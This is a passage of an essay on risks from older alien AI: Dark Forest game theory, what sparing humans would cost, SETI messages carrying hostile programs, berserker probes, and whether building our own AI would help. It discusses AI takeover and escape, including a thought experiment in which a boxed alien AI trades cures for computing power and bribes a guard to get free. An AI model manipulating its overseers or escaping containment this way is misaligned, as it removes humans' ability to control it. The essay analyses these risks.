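Naudé turns the hypothesis into two games, based on an earlier analysis by Yasser. In the first, Earth doesn't know that aliens live near Proxima Centauri, the closest star to the Sun, and has to decide whether to broadcast a signal. In the second, the aliens already know about Earth and decide whether to attack. A destroyed civilisation gets a payoff of −1, and its destroyer gets a positive payoff, g.

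| Game | What happens | Earth gets | The aliens get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | Earth broadcasts, the aliens reply | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcasting | Earth broadcasts, the aliens stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcasting | Earth broadcasts, the aliens strike | −1 | g |
| Broadcasting | Earth stays silent, the aliens stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcasting | Earth stays silent, the aliens broadcast | 0 | 0 |
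| Striking | The aliens strike | −1 | g |
| Striking | The aliens do nothing, Earth strikes | g | −1 |
| Striking | The aliens do nothing, Earth does nothing | 0 | 0 |

One can solve such games by starting from the last move. In the broadcasting game, the aliens move last. If Earth has broadcast, they get 0 for replying, 0 for staying silent and g for striking, so they strike, and Earth gets −1. If Earth has stayed silent, it gets 0 whatever they do. Earth should therefore stay silent.

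In the striking game, Earth moves last. If the aliens do nothing, Earth gets g for striking and 0 for doing nothing, so it strikes and the aliens get −1. The aliens can foresee this, so they strike first to get g instead of −1.

Both results depend on g being positive. Naudé describes g as the value of preventing a possible attack from Earth, but the aliens receive it even if Earth would never have attacked. They would destroy even an unarmed Earth, because they prefer g to 0. The hypothesis is supposed to show how fear leads to violence, but in this game the aliens would strike without any fear.

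Suppose instead that a strike brings no gain and a small loss. If the aliens leave Earth alone, Earth now prefers to do nothing. The aliens can foresee this too, and they would only lose by striking, so they also do nothing. The game ends in peace without either side having become kinder.

Uncertainty can bring back a reason to strike. Let p be the probability that Earth will destroy the aliens if they leave it alone. Let c be the cost of a strike, and r the probability that striking gets the aliens destroyed, by Earth or by someone else. They then expect −p from doing nothing and −(c + r) from striking, so they should strike only if

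p > c + r

If p is 1% and the cost is negligible, a 2% chance of fatal retaliation is enough to deter them. Naudé's games leave out retaliation, although he mentions that a strike might reveal the attacker's location.

Contact also has no value in the games. If a reply were worth more to the aliens than g, they would reply instead of striking, and Earth would have a reason to broadcast if it valued contact too. When the aliens broadcast to a silent Earth, the first game ends before Earth can strike, even though it would in the second game.

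Naudé himself warns that this picture may project human attitudes onto AIs. Humans evolved to see strangers as threats, and AIs have not been through the same process.

### Retaliation, old light and witnesses

In 2013, Janne Korhonen, then a graduate student in economics, compared interstellar conflict to the Cold War, when the threat of retaliation deterred both sides from using nuclear weapons. His paper *MAD with aliens?* concludes that rational aliens should avoid unprovoked attacks because they could hardly be sure of success. He expects conflicts between civilisations to be rare.

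He also thinks sending messages is fairly safe, because a paranoid listener has to consider that the message may be a trap to lure out hostile civilisations and destroy them. Interstellar missions worry him more, because the ability to travel between stars might itself look threatening. Naudé cites a similar warning that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilisation.

An attacker's information would also be out of date. Suppose the target is 100 light years away and the weapon travels at half the speed of light. The attacker sees the target as it was 100 years ago, and the weapon takes another 200 years to arrive. In those 300 years, a species that lived on one planet may have spread to hundreds of space habitats. The delay makes it riskier to strike, but it also gives the target time to become more dangerous, so a nervous civilisation might decide to attack at the first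 sign of life.

Third parties also give reasons both for and against attacking. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports the suggestion that neighbouring civilisations might see an attack and join the fight, which is a reason not to attack where others might be watching. But Lane points out that a weak civilisation could reveal a stronger one's location to enemies, by accident or on purpose, which is a reason to silence the weak civilisation before it finds out too much.

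*Colder Wars* disagrees with Korhonen, arguing that mutual deterrence will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Speed is one reason to take this seriously. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers a vessel so close to the speed of light that a year of flight lasts less than an hour on board. It would arrive only 0.15 seconds after the light from its launch. During the Cold War, each side expected to know who had attacked it and to have some weapons left to strike back. A civilisation whose planet was destroyed by such a vessel might not know who had attacked it or have any weapons left.

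A humanity without AI could do little to deter a machine that already occupies many galaxies. Humans could not destroy it, so they could not threaten serious retaliation. But for the same reason, it would have little to fear from them. In the formula above, p and r would both be close to zero, at least for humans. The machine's decision would depend mainly on what it wanted from the Solar System and whether it cared about the people there. Pre-emption is a more plausible motive for an AI that occupies only a few stars and could still lose a war.

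### Hiding while expanding

The Dark Forest hypothesis also fits badly with the rest of the argument, which assumes an AI that is openly expanding towards us. The hypothesis explains the empty sky by saying that every civilisation stays small and quiet because it fears being seen, but an expanding civilisation in Hanson and colleagues' model visibly changes whole galaxies.

One way to reconcile the two is to hide the home world and send out probes that find and destroy potential enemies before they become dangerous. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* calls the idea that a civilisation sends such probes the Berserker hypothesis. The strategy is especially attractive for a civilisation that itself travels at nearly the speed of light. At the speed mentioned above, a century elsewhere passes in about four days on board, so a planet that has just discovered radio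 could become a serious rival within a week of ship time.

However, if such hunters attacked every planet with life, they would have had plenty of time to attack this one. The oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a visible sign of life for around two billion years, and Lane thinks signs of complex life could be enough to attract a probe. Either no hunters are within reach, or they wait for something more specific than life, such as technology. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because of the selection effect Tegmark and Bostrom describe.

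Lane also argues that if even one civilisation in the galaxy follows the rule of the dark forest, all the others there live in a dark forest, whether they believe in it or not. But they are in danger only if that civilisation can find and reach them, and staying hidden makes both harder.

### What it would cost to leave humans alone

In a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano complains that Soares doesn't ask how much an AI would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guesses that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thinks keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI built here by closer to a month than a year, which would hardly reduce the resources it could eventually obtain.

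An AI that arrived from elsewhere might have to give up an even smaller share of its resources to leave the Sun alone. The smallest territory in Hanson and colleagues' range is 100,000 galaxies, most of them much smaller than the Milky Way, with about 10 trillion stars in total. The Sun would be one ten-trillionth of those stars, and the same share of humanity's current income is about $10 a year. The AI would not have to slow its expansion either, since its probes could go to other stars.

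Even a machine that wanted the Sun's energy could leave the Earth its sunlight, which is only about half a billionth of what the Sun gives off. The machine would have to leave a gap in its collectors and keep their waste heat from killing people, but these seem like small problems for something that can rebuild a solar system.

Christiano concludes that an AI that cared about humans even slightly would probably spare them. He points out that people would willingly spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things, including the environment and the wishes of gods they don't believe in. He can't think of a plausible account of AI psychology that would justify being confident that an AI won't care at all. If AI built on Earth takes over, he puts the chance that billions of people die closer to 50% than to 99%.

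Another commenter estimates that if misaligned AI takes over, there is a 50% chance that it kills more than 99% of people and, if it does, a two-thirds chance that it kills everyone else. That makes extinction about 33% likely after a takeover. In a later note, the commenter lowers the 50% estimate to about 20%.

These estimates are about AI built on Earth, and the reasons behind them apply only partly to a visitor. Christiano thinks people are most likely to die because AIs are fighting one another and can't risk being slow or generous. A visitor might be in a similar race with a rival front, but otherwise it would have plenty of time. He also worries that a weak AI may have to kill people in order to win, but an AI that had crossed intergalactic space would hardly be that weak. However, he expects that an AI might care a little about the civilisation that created it, and a visitor would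 not have been created by humans.

The AI might still want something from the civilisation. Lane argues that the most valuable thing on an inhabited planet is information, because evolution and culture take a different course everywhere. His example is Velcro, whose inventor got the idea from seeds that stuck to his clothes. A civilisation on a planet without hooked seeds might never think of it. Humans would also keep producing new art, inventions and history, so the AI might find them worth watching for thousands of years.

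In Lane's scenario, the watcher spares its subjects until it decides that the danger they pose outweighs the value of the information they provide, and then it destroys them. He names progress in AI as the main reason that humans might soon seem dangerous. Humans could therefore remain safe for much longer if they never built superintelligence. But a machine might also scan everything on the planet once and run its own simulations, after which it would need a good copy more than living people.

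### Why a low cost may not be enough

Soares's main reply is that how little an AI would give up by sparing humans doesn't matter if it places no value on them. If it wants as much energy as possible, it will prefer even a tiny amount to none. It would need some reason to leave humans alone. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

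Christiano accepts that when an AI has so little at stake, a slight wish to have humans gone would decide the outcome as easily as a slight wish to keep them. An AI might also care somewhat about "something like humans" but prefer an improved version. Soares compares this to people who set out to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals. They might change nature so much that little of the original was left.

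Soares also does not expect trade to protect anyone for long. People keep cows because they can't yet turn the same material into something they want more. They kept far fewer horses once they had cars, and those that remain survive mostly because some people like them. A sufficiently advanced AI could use the atoms in a human body to make a better trading partner, or a machine that works without payment.

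He also argues that killing people may be easier than watching them. A machine that let humans live would have to make sure they never built a dangerous rival, even if they tried to evade its surveillance. Another commenter replies that running several superintelligent guards for each person would not take much more energy than the person's own body. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use about one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. At that level of energy use, surveillance is a serious burden only for an AI that is still short of resources.

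Other people hope that an AI would be generous for reasons of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual example, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. On the theories that Soares favours, two identical paperclip maximisers would cooperate, since each knows that its copy will make the same choice. Some people infer that such an AI would also cooperate with humans.

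Soares thinks this is a misunderstanding. The machine cooperates with its copy because it gets more paperclips that way. If it played against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, it would betray the rock, because the rock will do the same thing whatever the machine does. To give the machine a reason to cooperate with them, humans would have to understand it well enough to tell whether it would keep a promise, and treat it differently if it wouldn't.

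People who have an AI locked up must decide whether to release it. Humans would be in an even weaker position against an older AI, because it would already be free and they would have nothing comparable to offer it.

Other aliens might trade with the AI to save the civilisation's people. Soares thinks an AI might scan human brains before destroying the bodies, in case it later met aliens who wanted to buy the scans. Kind aliens might then give the scanned people somewhere to live. He is less hopeful that distant benefactors would buy a whole star system for them, since they would have many other uses for their resources.

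### Whether other powers would protect the weak

An older AI might also spare humans because more powerful civilisations expected it to. Bostrom calls the entities with the most influence over the cosmos the "cosmic host". They might be superintelligences, galactic civilisations, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods, for example. They may have developed norms, much as countries have agreed on rules for war. Norms could arise because the members came to share values or dealt with one another directly. They could also arise among members that never meet, if each can predict what the others would do and adjusts its own behaviour.

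Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, but his reasons don't place it near the Earth. They include the possibilities that the universe is infinite and that we live in a simulation. He considers it far from certain, and arguably not even likely, that the observable universe contains other civilisations. A host outside the observable universe couldn't send anyone to stop an attack. It could still reward or punish an AI indirectly, by doing something the AI cares about in a region the host controls. For this to protect humans, the AI would have to believe in the host, guess its wishes correctly and expect it to act on them.

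The norms would also have to include humans. Bostrom suggests that the host may care about the welfare of individuals in places it doesn't control, but he does not argue that its rules would protect a weak newcomer. He lists several ways it might weigh its members' wishes. Humans might have some influence if each civilisation had one vote, but would have almost none if votes were allocated in proportion to available energy.

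Powerful groups can also make peace at everyone else's expense. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* notes that several AIs could agree on how to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another commenter compares this to colonial powers, which constantly fought one another.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) objects that Bostrom's proposal relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences want, whether aliens are rational and expansionist, and whether advanced minds come to think alike. The same uncertainty affects the Dark Forest hypothesis, which also depends on what unknown minds would conclude about one another. I would therefore count possible cosmic norms as a reason to doubt premise D, but not as a protection humans could rely on.

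### Evolved aliens and misaligned machines

How the AI would treat humans depends heavily on who built it and whether it still obeys them. If it faithfully serves its makers, humans are effectively dealing with an evolved species. If it is misaligned, its goals may be unlike those of any evolved species.

Evolved aliens are more likely than an AI to share some human values. To develop advanced technology, their ancestors probably had to communicate, cooperate and give up immediate rewards for later ones. A species like that might also have developed curiosity, friendship or sympathy. But a species organised like an ant colony might care about nothing outside the colony.

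Soares expects a better outcome from evolved aliens mainly because some of them might be compassionate. He imagines an AI destroying a species and selling scans of its minds to aliens, who rescue those minds because they care about strangers. He thinks humans might do the same for others. However, he does not consider it safe to rely on this, since the aliens might not be nice.

Lane is more pessimistic. He argues that empathy evolves to help members of a species deal with one another, and is unlikely to extend to completely unrelated creatures. Humans are a partial counterexample, since many of them care about animals. But humans also eat billions of animals every year, so aliens as kind as humans might still treat us badly.

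A misaligned AI that learned from its makers' culture might have goals that include a distorted version of their concern for others. This gives only limited reason for hope, because a goal that usually keeps people alive while an AI is weak may have a quite different result once the AI can get exactly what it wants. For instance, an AI that valued signs of happiness might get rid of the people once it could produce those signs without them.

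Evolved aliens have a disadvantage of their own, since they might care too much about how humans live. An indifferent machine that left the planet alone would have no reason to change human culture, but aliens with strong moral views might decide that humans should stop eating meat, having children or making their own choices.

### Survival without control

Soares's 80% includes cases in which humans survive but no longer control their future. To see how much this matters, suppose that evolved aliens who overpower humanity kill everyone 10% of the time, and that a misaligned alien AI does so 70% of the time. These figures are invented. With Soares's 50% for the aliens and 30% for the AI, the chance of extinction would be

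0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 26%

In the other 54%, somebody else would be in charge. Humans might live in a reserve, continue as stored minds on a computer the size of an asteroid, or keep the Earth but never be allowed to leave. Some of these lives could be pleasant, and others worse than death.

Soares doesn't try hard to estimate how likely each of these is. He mainly wants humanity's descendants to fill the reachable universe with something wonderful, and by that standard a future on one asteroid loses nearly everything. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* replies that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter thinks it is misleading to tell people they will almost certainly die if the real expectation is that humans will survive with a small share of the resources.

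The distinction matters especially for a humanity without AI. Confinement to one planet would be an enormous loss if humanity had settled thousands of stars. But if it had never wanted to leave the Solar System, an older AI that took the rest of the galaxy and left the Sun alone might change little about people's lives, except that they would now depend on its permission.

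## Dangerous messages and machines already in the Solar System

On the grabby aliens model, the chance that an expansion front arrives this century is about one in 33 million. That figure excludes two ways an older AI could harm humans without its front reaching them. It could send a message, which travels at the speed of light and might arrive millions of years before any probe, or it could have left a machine in the Solar System long ago.

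### Messages that need human help

A SETI attack is an alien message containing a program or design that serves the sender once somebody runs or builds it. The idea began as fiction. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 television series by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, scientists build a computer from instructions received by radio, and it tries to take over humanity.

Richard Carrigan of Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, turned the idea into a research question in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004), where he worried that a signal might infect the computers that analysed it. According to the SETI League, a group that supports searches for alien signals, he wanted a decontamination process like the one used for the first Moon rocks. Leech, in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, replied that hackers on Earth study a system before they attack it, or at least watch how it responds.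 A sender many light years away can do neither, and would have to guess the computer's design. Leech considers an extinction-level asteroid impact a far greater worry.

In SC Media's *ET could hack internet*, the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak gives another reason for calm. Radio searches average the signal over time, which destroys any detailed content. That protects people only until the first detection, because astronomers would surely then build instruments to read the signal.

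Leech's objection is convincing against a virus that spreads by itself, but not against a message that people decode and run on purpose. Carrigan's second paper, summarised in Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), stresses that a sender can transmit huge amounts of information cheaply, and that a message could easily be too long for people to see its purpose. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, describes a message that teaches its readers a language, explains a simple computer, supplies a program for it and gives them a reason to run it, such as a cure for every disease or power over other countries. The sender would not need to know how human computers work, because the simplest possible computers are much alike everywhere and people could easily simulate one in software. If the program were an AI that took over, it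 could use the Solar System's resources to send the same message onward.

For an attack by message to work, the dangerous AI has to be small enough to send. Turchin cites Carrigan's estimate that a human mind amounts to roughly a gigabyte, which would take about two and a half years to send at 100 bits per second. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could be that small. The sender's ships must also be much slower than light, or the message would have little advantage over them.

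Turchin expects dangerous messages to outnumber honest ones because they copy themselves. He estimates that humans use a hundred-millionth of their resources on messages to aliens, whereas a civilisation controlled by such an AI might use most of its resources. It would then send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy civilisation, so one such civilisation for every ten million healthy ones would make half of all signals dangerous.

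This calculation assumes that an attack has already succeeded somewhere and that healthy civilisations send as little as humans do. It also implies that senders would compete to be noticed, so astronomers should see many strong signals from different places. Turchin acknowledges that they don't, and he regards the overall risk as minor.

### Whether anyone could read such a message safely

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody could be certain they had made a complex message harmless. People could print a short text or a simple picture and study it on paper. A long message would need a computer, and some of its content might be code that didn't look like code. If the sender had compressed the message, for instance, reading it would mean running the sender's instructions for unpacking it.

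They then imagine the most careful test they can think of, in which a government runs an alien AI on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for slightly more computing power. The trade seems reasonable, but after that there is no obvious place to stop. The AI might also make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. If news of the experiment leaked, people on Earth might campaign for the AI's release.

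Hippke and Learned conclude that if the AI has some chance of escaping in each period, it will eventually be free. With a 1% chance each year, it would have a 63% chance of escaping within a century. This is a reason to end the experiment early, since destroying the computer after one year would limit the risk to 1%. Hippke and Learned think the danger is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives.

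The simplest defence is not to run the program, but this works only if everybody who has it refuses. Turchin notes that a private dish a few metres across could receive the signal if it repeats and is strong enough. Governments that would rather leave the program alone might run it for fear that a rival would do so first. Desperate people might also have a good reason to take the risk. In Turchin's example, a civilisation with a 1% chance of survival receives a program that is equally likely to save it or kill it, so running the program raises its chance of survival to 50%.

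Turchin thinks civilisations are vulnerable to dangerous messages for only a few decades, between building radio telescopes and building their own advanced AI. If humanity never built superintelligence, this period would not end. However, humanity would then already have a way to stop everyone from building one, and the same ban could cover alien programs. A message containing such a program would still make the ban harder to enforce, because anyone who wanted to break it could skip the research.

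### Barnett's argument about signals sent ahead of a front

In 2022 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett considered whether the expanding civilisations in Hanson and colleagues' model would also send such messages. New species can arise where a civilisation's light has arrived but its probes have not, and the civilisation could use a message to take them over long before the probes get there. Barnett thinks a continuous broadcast would be worth the resources for a civilisation that large.

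Barnett also gives strong reasons for doubt. If a civilisation expands at 99% of the speed of light, as Armstrong and Sandberg's design allows, the region that its light has reached but it has not is only 3% of the volume the light has reached, so few species would ever be in a position to listen. If it expands more slowly, it should be visible in the sky by the time it is close enough to send us messages. A sender could also attract attention easily. Barnett cites Wei Dai's point that astronomers find quasars across the universe, although a quasar is only about 100 times as bright as a galaxy. Anyone near enough to reach us is therefore either not trying very hard or trying not to be noticed too early.

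Barnett suggests a reason for the second possibility. When Karl Jansky detected radio waves from space in the early 1930s, nobody had a computer that could run an alien program. If a message had been detected then, people would have had decades to study it and agree on what to do. A signal detectable only with better equipment would reach a species that already had powerful computers and might put the content online within days. Barnett admits that this is hard to believe.

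He declines to draw a conclusion, but he thinks there is a 99% chance that at least one of the objections makes the risk minimal. If none does, he puts the chance that listening for signals causes human extinction in the next 1,000 years at 10–20%. Multiplying this by the remaining 1% gives an overall risk of 0.1–0.2%, which he calls highly non-robust. Spread evenly over the thousand years, that is between one in 10,000 and one in 5,000 per century, thousands of times higher than the estimate for an arriving front. But the result depends almost entirely on the 99%. Raising it to 99.99% would make the risk a hundred times lower, and there is no evidence that could show which judgment is better.

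*SETI@home* (2025) reports that astronomers are now using a much larger telescope to check a few hundred candidate signals that the project selected from 14 years of radio data. Each more sensitive search that finds nothing makes a message of the kind Barnett imagines less likely.

### Why listening could be more dangerous than broadcasting

Public warnings about aliens, including Hawking's, mostly concern attracting their attention. Turchin and Denkenberger think listening is more dangerous, partly because many more civilisations could be involved. They expect human broadcasts to reach only the nearest few hundred light years before humans have a superintelligence to defend them. But humans might receive a powerful signal from a billion light years away, and Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that the region within that distance contains perhaps ten billion times as many stars.

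A broadcast also has to reach the aliens before they can respond. If aliens 100 light years away noticed the first radio transmissions from around 1900, humans could not see a reaction until about 2100. But a harmful message could have been sent before humans evolved, and would become a danger as soon as they had the equipment to receive it. A broadcast may also reveal little, because aliens able to attack the Earth could probably have learned from its atmosphere that it has life, and might have visited already.

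These are good reasons to think that listening exposes humans to more possible attackers. Whether it is more dangerous than broadcasting also depends on what happens afterwards. People who receive a message can still leave it alone, but nobody can take back a broadcast. Cooper (2026) also points out in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* that a detection can't hurt anyone if astronomers can't make out a message in the signal.

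### What the post-detection protocols require

Since 1989, the International Academy of Astronautics has published guidance for astronomers who detect alien intelligence. It revised the guidance in 2010 and began another revision in 2022. In *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025) report that they invited more than 350 people to comment on a draft and received 30 responses. The wording on replies to aliens was still being debated at that stage.

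The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (final text, 1 June 2026) tells astronomers to verify a signal thoroughly and then report it to the public, other scientists and the United Nations. Their report should include the underlying data and "any detected information content", and they should store the data in at least two places where other scientists can use it. Astronomers should send no reply until after international consultations.

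The declaration calls for "safe, reliable, and resilient handling of data", but neither it nor the September 2025 draft specifies whether anyone may run a program or build a device that a message describes. Garrett, who led the revision, told Cooper that concern about harmful messages is legitimate and that the new protocols do not explicitly address it, although the rules on data may reduce the risk indirectly. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) also plans a permanent sub-committee, including experts in social science, law and ethics, to advise after a detection. Neither the announcement nor the declaration mentions computer security.

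Turchin wants almost the opposite approach. He would have a small group keep the signal's location and full content secret, forbid everyone to follow its instructions, and use a satellite to jam it if it seemed dangerous. He thinks it would be best to postpone the search until humans have an advanced AI of their own. But secrecy would make it easier for countries to hoard what they receive, and Cooper thinks the greatest risk may come from countries hoarding or fighting over it.

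A rule against running alien programs would not require secrecy. The academy could include one in the best-practice guidelines it plans as a supplement to the declaration. It could not force anyone to obey, because Garrett and colleagues present the declaration as the shared responsibility of researchers, not as something institutions sign.

### Berserkers and other machines that wait

An older AI's machine might already be in the Solar System. Ronald Bracewell suggested in 1960 that aliens might make contact through a probe rather than a radio signal. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) notes that ancient probes could still be watching humans and reporting on them, or could have stopped working long ago. In the early 1980s, Robert Freitas used telescopes to look for such probes near the Lagrange points, where gravity lets a small object keep its position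 relative to two larger ones.

The most threatening version is the berserker hypothesis, named after the self-copying war machines in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction. The astronomer and novelist David Brin analysed it as an explanation for the silence in space. In a passage quoted in IFLScience's *The Berserker Hypothesis*, he writes that "it need only happen once" for berserkers to spread through the galaxy and keep it quiet. They would then kill each new species soon after it discovered radio. Brin also speculated that past mass extinctions on Earth might be traces of such machines.

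Humans have used radio for more than a century without being attacked. A berserker in the Solar System would have detected the signals within hours, so if one is here, it does not attack at the first sign of radio. The lack of an attack is much weaker evidence about distant machines, because if people began transmitting around 1900, only a berserker within about 63 light years could have detected the signals and reached the Earth by now.

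*Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) used game theory to study the "deadly probes" scenario. According to Turchin and Denkenberger's summary, it found the scenario unlikely because humans still exist and nobody sees "probe wars". If several civilisations had sent out berserkers, those machines would presumably meet and fight, since other berserkers would be more dangerous to them than a species with radio. This is a good argument against a galaxy with many berserker makers, but it is weaker against Brin's version, where one maker got there first and had no rivals left to fight.

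Berserkers might also hunt other probes. Universe Today describes work by Duncan Forgan on self-replicating probes that turn into predators and destroy the rest. But in the passage of his paper reproduced in Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021), Forgan writes that large numbers of prey would survive throughout the galaxy. Predators therefore would not explain why nobody has found any probes, so not finding any gives little reason to believe in berserkers of this kind.

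### Whether building AI could trigger an attack

A hidden machine might tolerate animals, cities and radio but still have a strong reason to stop a superintelligence. Turchin and Denkenberger consider an older AI that has already occupied this region and is saving its resources for a colder universe, as in the aestivation hypothesis. To protect them, it must keep rivals from appearing in its territory, so its machines would have to stop humans from creating a self-improving AI. They could not safely wait for long, because under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a civilisation would take Mercury apart in about 31 years and then launch probes that would be very hard to catch.

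This reverses Naudé's argument for building AI faster, because a humanity that builds a superintelligence for protection may bring on the attack.

It is hard to explain why the guard would have waited until now. It could have prevented any future rival most easily by sterilising the Earth when there were only microbes, and it had billions of years to do so. It may want to learn from what evolves here, like the watcher in Lane's scenario, or its makers may have given it some concern for living things. Turchin and Denkenberger mention a possible "space zoo", whose keepers might protect humans from other catastrophes.

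If an older AI has left machines to guard against new superintelligences, their distance from Earth may largely determine what triggers an attack. A distant guard might learn about a new superintelligence too late, so it would have to strike at an earlier sign, such as life or cities. A guard on the Moon could watch human laboratories and act within seconds. AI is therefore a plausible trigger only if there is a guard close to Earth.

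A guard that had waited might not kill anyone, because it would only have to stop the project, perhaps by destroying computers or the factories that make them. Soares argues that a machine may find it easier to kill people than to watch them forever, but watching is evidently not very hard for a guard that has already observed the Earth for millions of years. If it waited because it valued information or cared about living things, it would have the same reasons to spare humans when it acted.

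Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that weapons from an ancient war could still be lying dormant, like land mines, and that humans might come across dangerous artefacts as they explore the Solar System. Humans who mined the asteroids would face these dangers even if they had refused to build AI.

### Evidence for or against a hidden machine

Human survival so far is evidence against machines triggered by early developments, but not against one triggered only by superintelligence. As an invented example, suppose there was a 1% chance of a hidden machine that would kill everyone, and that it was equally likely to react to any one of ten developments, nine of which have already happened. Survival then lowers the chance that the machine exists to about 0.1%, but if it does exist, its trigger must be the tenth development. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a selection effect weakens this evidence.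 If the effect made survival worthless as evidence, the chance would stay at 1%.

Progress in AI provides similar evidence. Each more capable system that people build without interference rules out a guard that would have reacted to it. However, a confident guard could wait until just before a system became able to resist, so the lack of interference would not show that it was safe to continue.

Searching for the machines themselves would avoid this problem. The Moon is a good place to look, because its surface changes so slowly that an object left there hundreds of millions of years ago might still be recognisable. A search that found nothing would be evidence against large probes, but hardly any evidence against small ones. Turchin and Denkenberger think alien machines could be as small as cells and able to disguise themselves. They do not think UFO sightings are useful evidence, since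 people have explained strange things in the sky as angels, airships or spacecraft, depending on the period.

If a search found a machine, much would depend on whether it still worked. A working machine would confirm the first three premises of the argument, since an older AI, or at least one of its probes, would have arrived. A broken one would show that someone had once reached the Solar System, but also that their machines can fail. It might still contain intact programs, and anyone who copied and ran them would be taking the same risk as with an interstellar message.

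## Whether building our own AI would protect us

The argument gives humans a reason to build superintelligence only if having one would let them survive an encounter they would otherwise lose. An AI built on Earth would be far more capable than humans, but it might still lose to an older AI that may have had a billion years longer to develop.

### A billion years behind

An AI of our own would help only if technology has a ceiling and our AI can get close to it before meeting the older one. Suppose there is no ceiling, and technology improves forever but by only 1% every million years. An AI with a head start of a billion years would be about 21,000 times better by whatever measure is improving, and the younger AI would never catch up. Now suppose there is a ceiling, and any AI closes half of its remaining distance to it every thousand years. An AI would be within 0.1% of the ceiling after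 10,000 years, and another billion years would add almost nothing.

Known physics sets other ceilings besides the speed of light. No technology can get more than 9 × 10^16 joules out of a kilogram of matter. Energy also limits computation, because a system with little energy can't change quickly from one state to another. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a computer with energy E can perform at most

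2E ÷ (πħ)

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram of matter, that is about 5 × 10^50. A kilogram of today's best hardware performs very roughly 10^15, so there is room for about 119 more doublings. At one doubling every two years, they would take about 240 years, and at one every century, about 12,000 years. Lloyd's limit applies to a computer that turns its whole mass into energy, so practical machines would probably stop improving much earlier.

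We could be wrong about these limits, since physics is unfinished. *What might we infer about optimized futures?* argues that ultimate limits can exist even if we are mistaken about where they lie, and that there is weaker evidence that no limits exist. This is convincing, but the existence of a limit doesn't ensure that a young AI could catch up. If the limit takes 500 million years to approach, a billion-year-old AI would be near it and ours might not be.

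A limit on hardware also doesn't limit knowledge in the same way. A machine with only 300 yes-or-no design choices has about 10^90 possible versions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An older AI could keep finding better designs and strategies for a billion years without breaking any physical law. Nobody knows whether the later discoveries would be important enough to decide a war.

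How much a head start matters also depends on when the two AIs meet. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. If that happened, and the grabby aliens model is right about how far apart civilisations are, our AI would probably have hundreds of millions of years before it met another AI. It would have hardly any time if the older AI were already in the Solar System. Soares adds that an older AI's head start in years is probably no longer than its distance in light years. Aliens who evolved a billion years before humans, for example, are probably more than a billion light years away, because otherwise they would have arrived.

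### Getting there first

An AI with that much time could settle a large region before anyone else reached it. In the grabby aliens model, expanding civilisations stop where they meet, and each keeps what it has. In *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, an earlier version of their paper, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call this a simplification that they need only for calculating final territories, and they do not argue that the stronger side would stop.

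If it did stop, even a late starter could hold a large territory. Suppose two AIs begin a distance D apart and expand at the same speed v, and the younger one starts a time H after the older one. The older AI covers a distance vH before the younger one sets out, and they split the rest equally:

younger AI's reach = (D − vH) ÷ 2

older AI's reach = (D + vH) ÷ 2

Suppose D is a billion light years, H is 100 million years, and both AIs spread at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the older AI has covered 50 million light years when the younger one starts. They meet 950 million years later, when the younger AI has advanced 475 million light years and the older one 525 million. If both also spread in every other direction and meet nobody else, the younger AI eventually holds about 47.5% of the volume they occupy and the older one 52.5%.

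| Head start | Speed of both fronts | Younger AI's share | Older AI's share | Time until they meet, from the younger AI's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million years | 50% of light speed | 47.5% | 52.5% | 950 million years |
| 100 million years | 99% | 45% | 55% | 455 million years |
| 1 billion years | 50% | 25% | 75% | 500 million years |
| 1 billion years | 99% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 5 million years |

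In the bottom row, the older AI has almost arrived when the younger one begins. But if the younger AI loses only a few per cent of the volume from a delay of 100 million years, it would lose very little from a shorter one. If both AIs expand at half the speed of light, starting 10,000 years later would move the boundary between them by 2,500 light years.

Occupying a region might protect it by leaving less for a newcomer to take. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a wave of AI from Earth would use up the raw materials that an alien wave needs to copy itself, but that a superior AI could still seize star systems whose occupants were using their energy slowly. Using their energy quickly would leave little to steal, but also little to fight with. Occupants who saved it for a colder universe, as in the aestivation hypothesis, would have to guard it for more than a trillion years.

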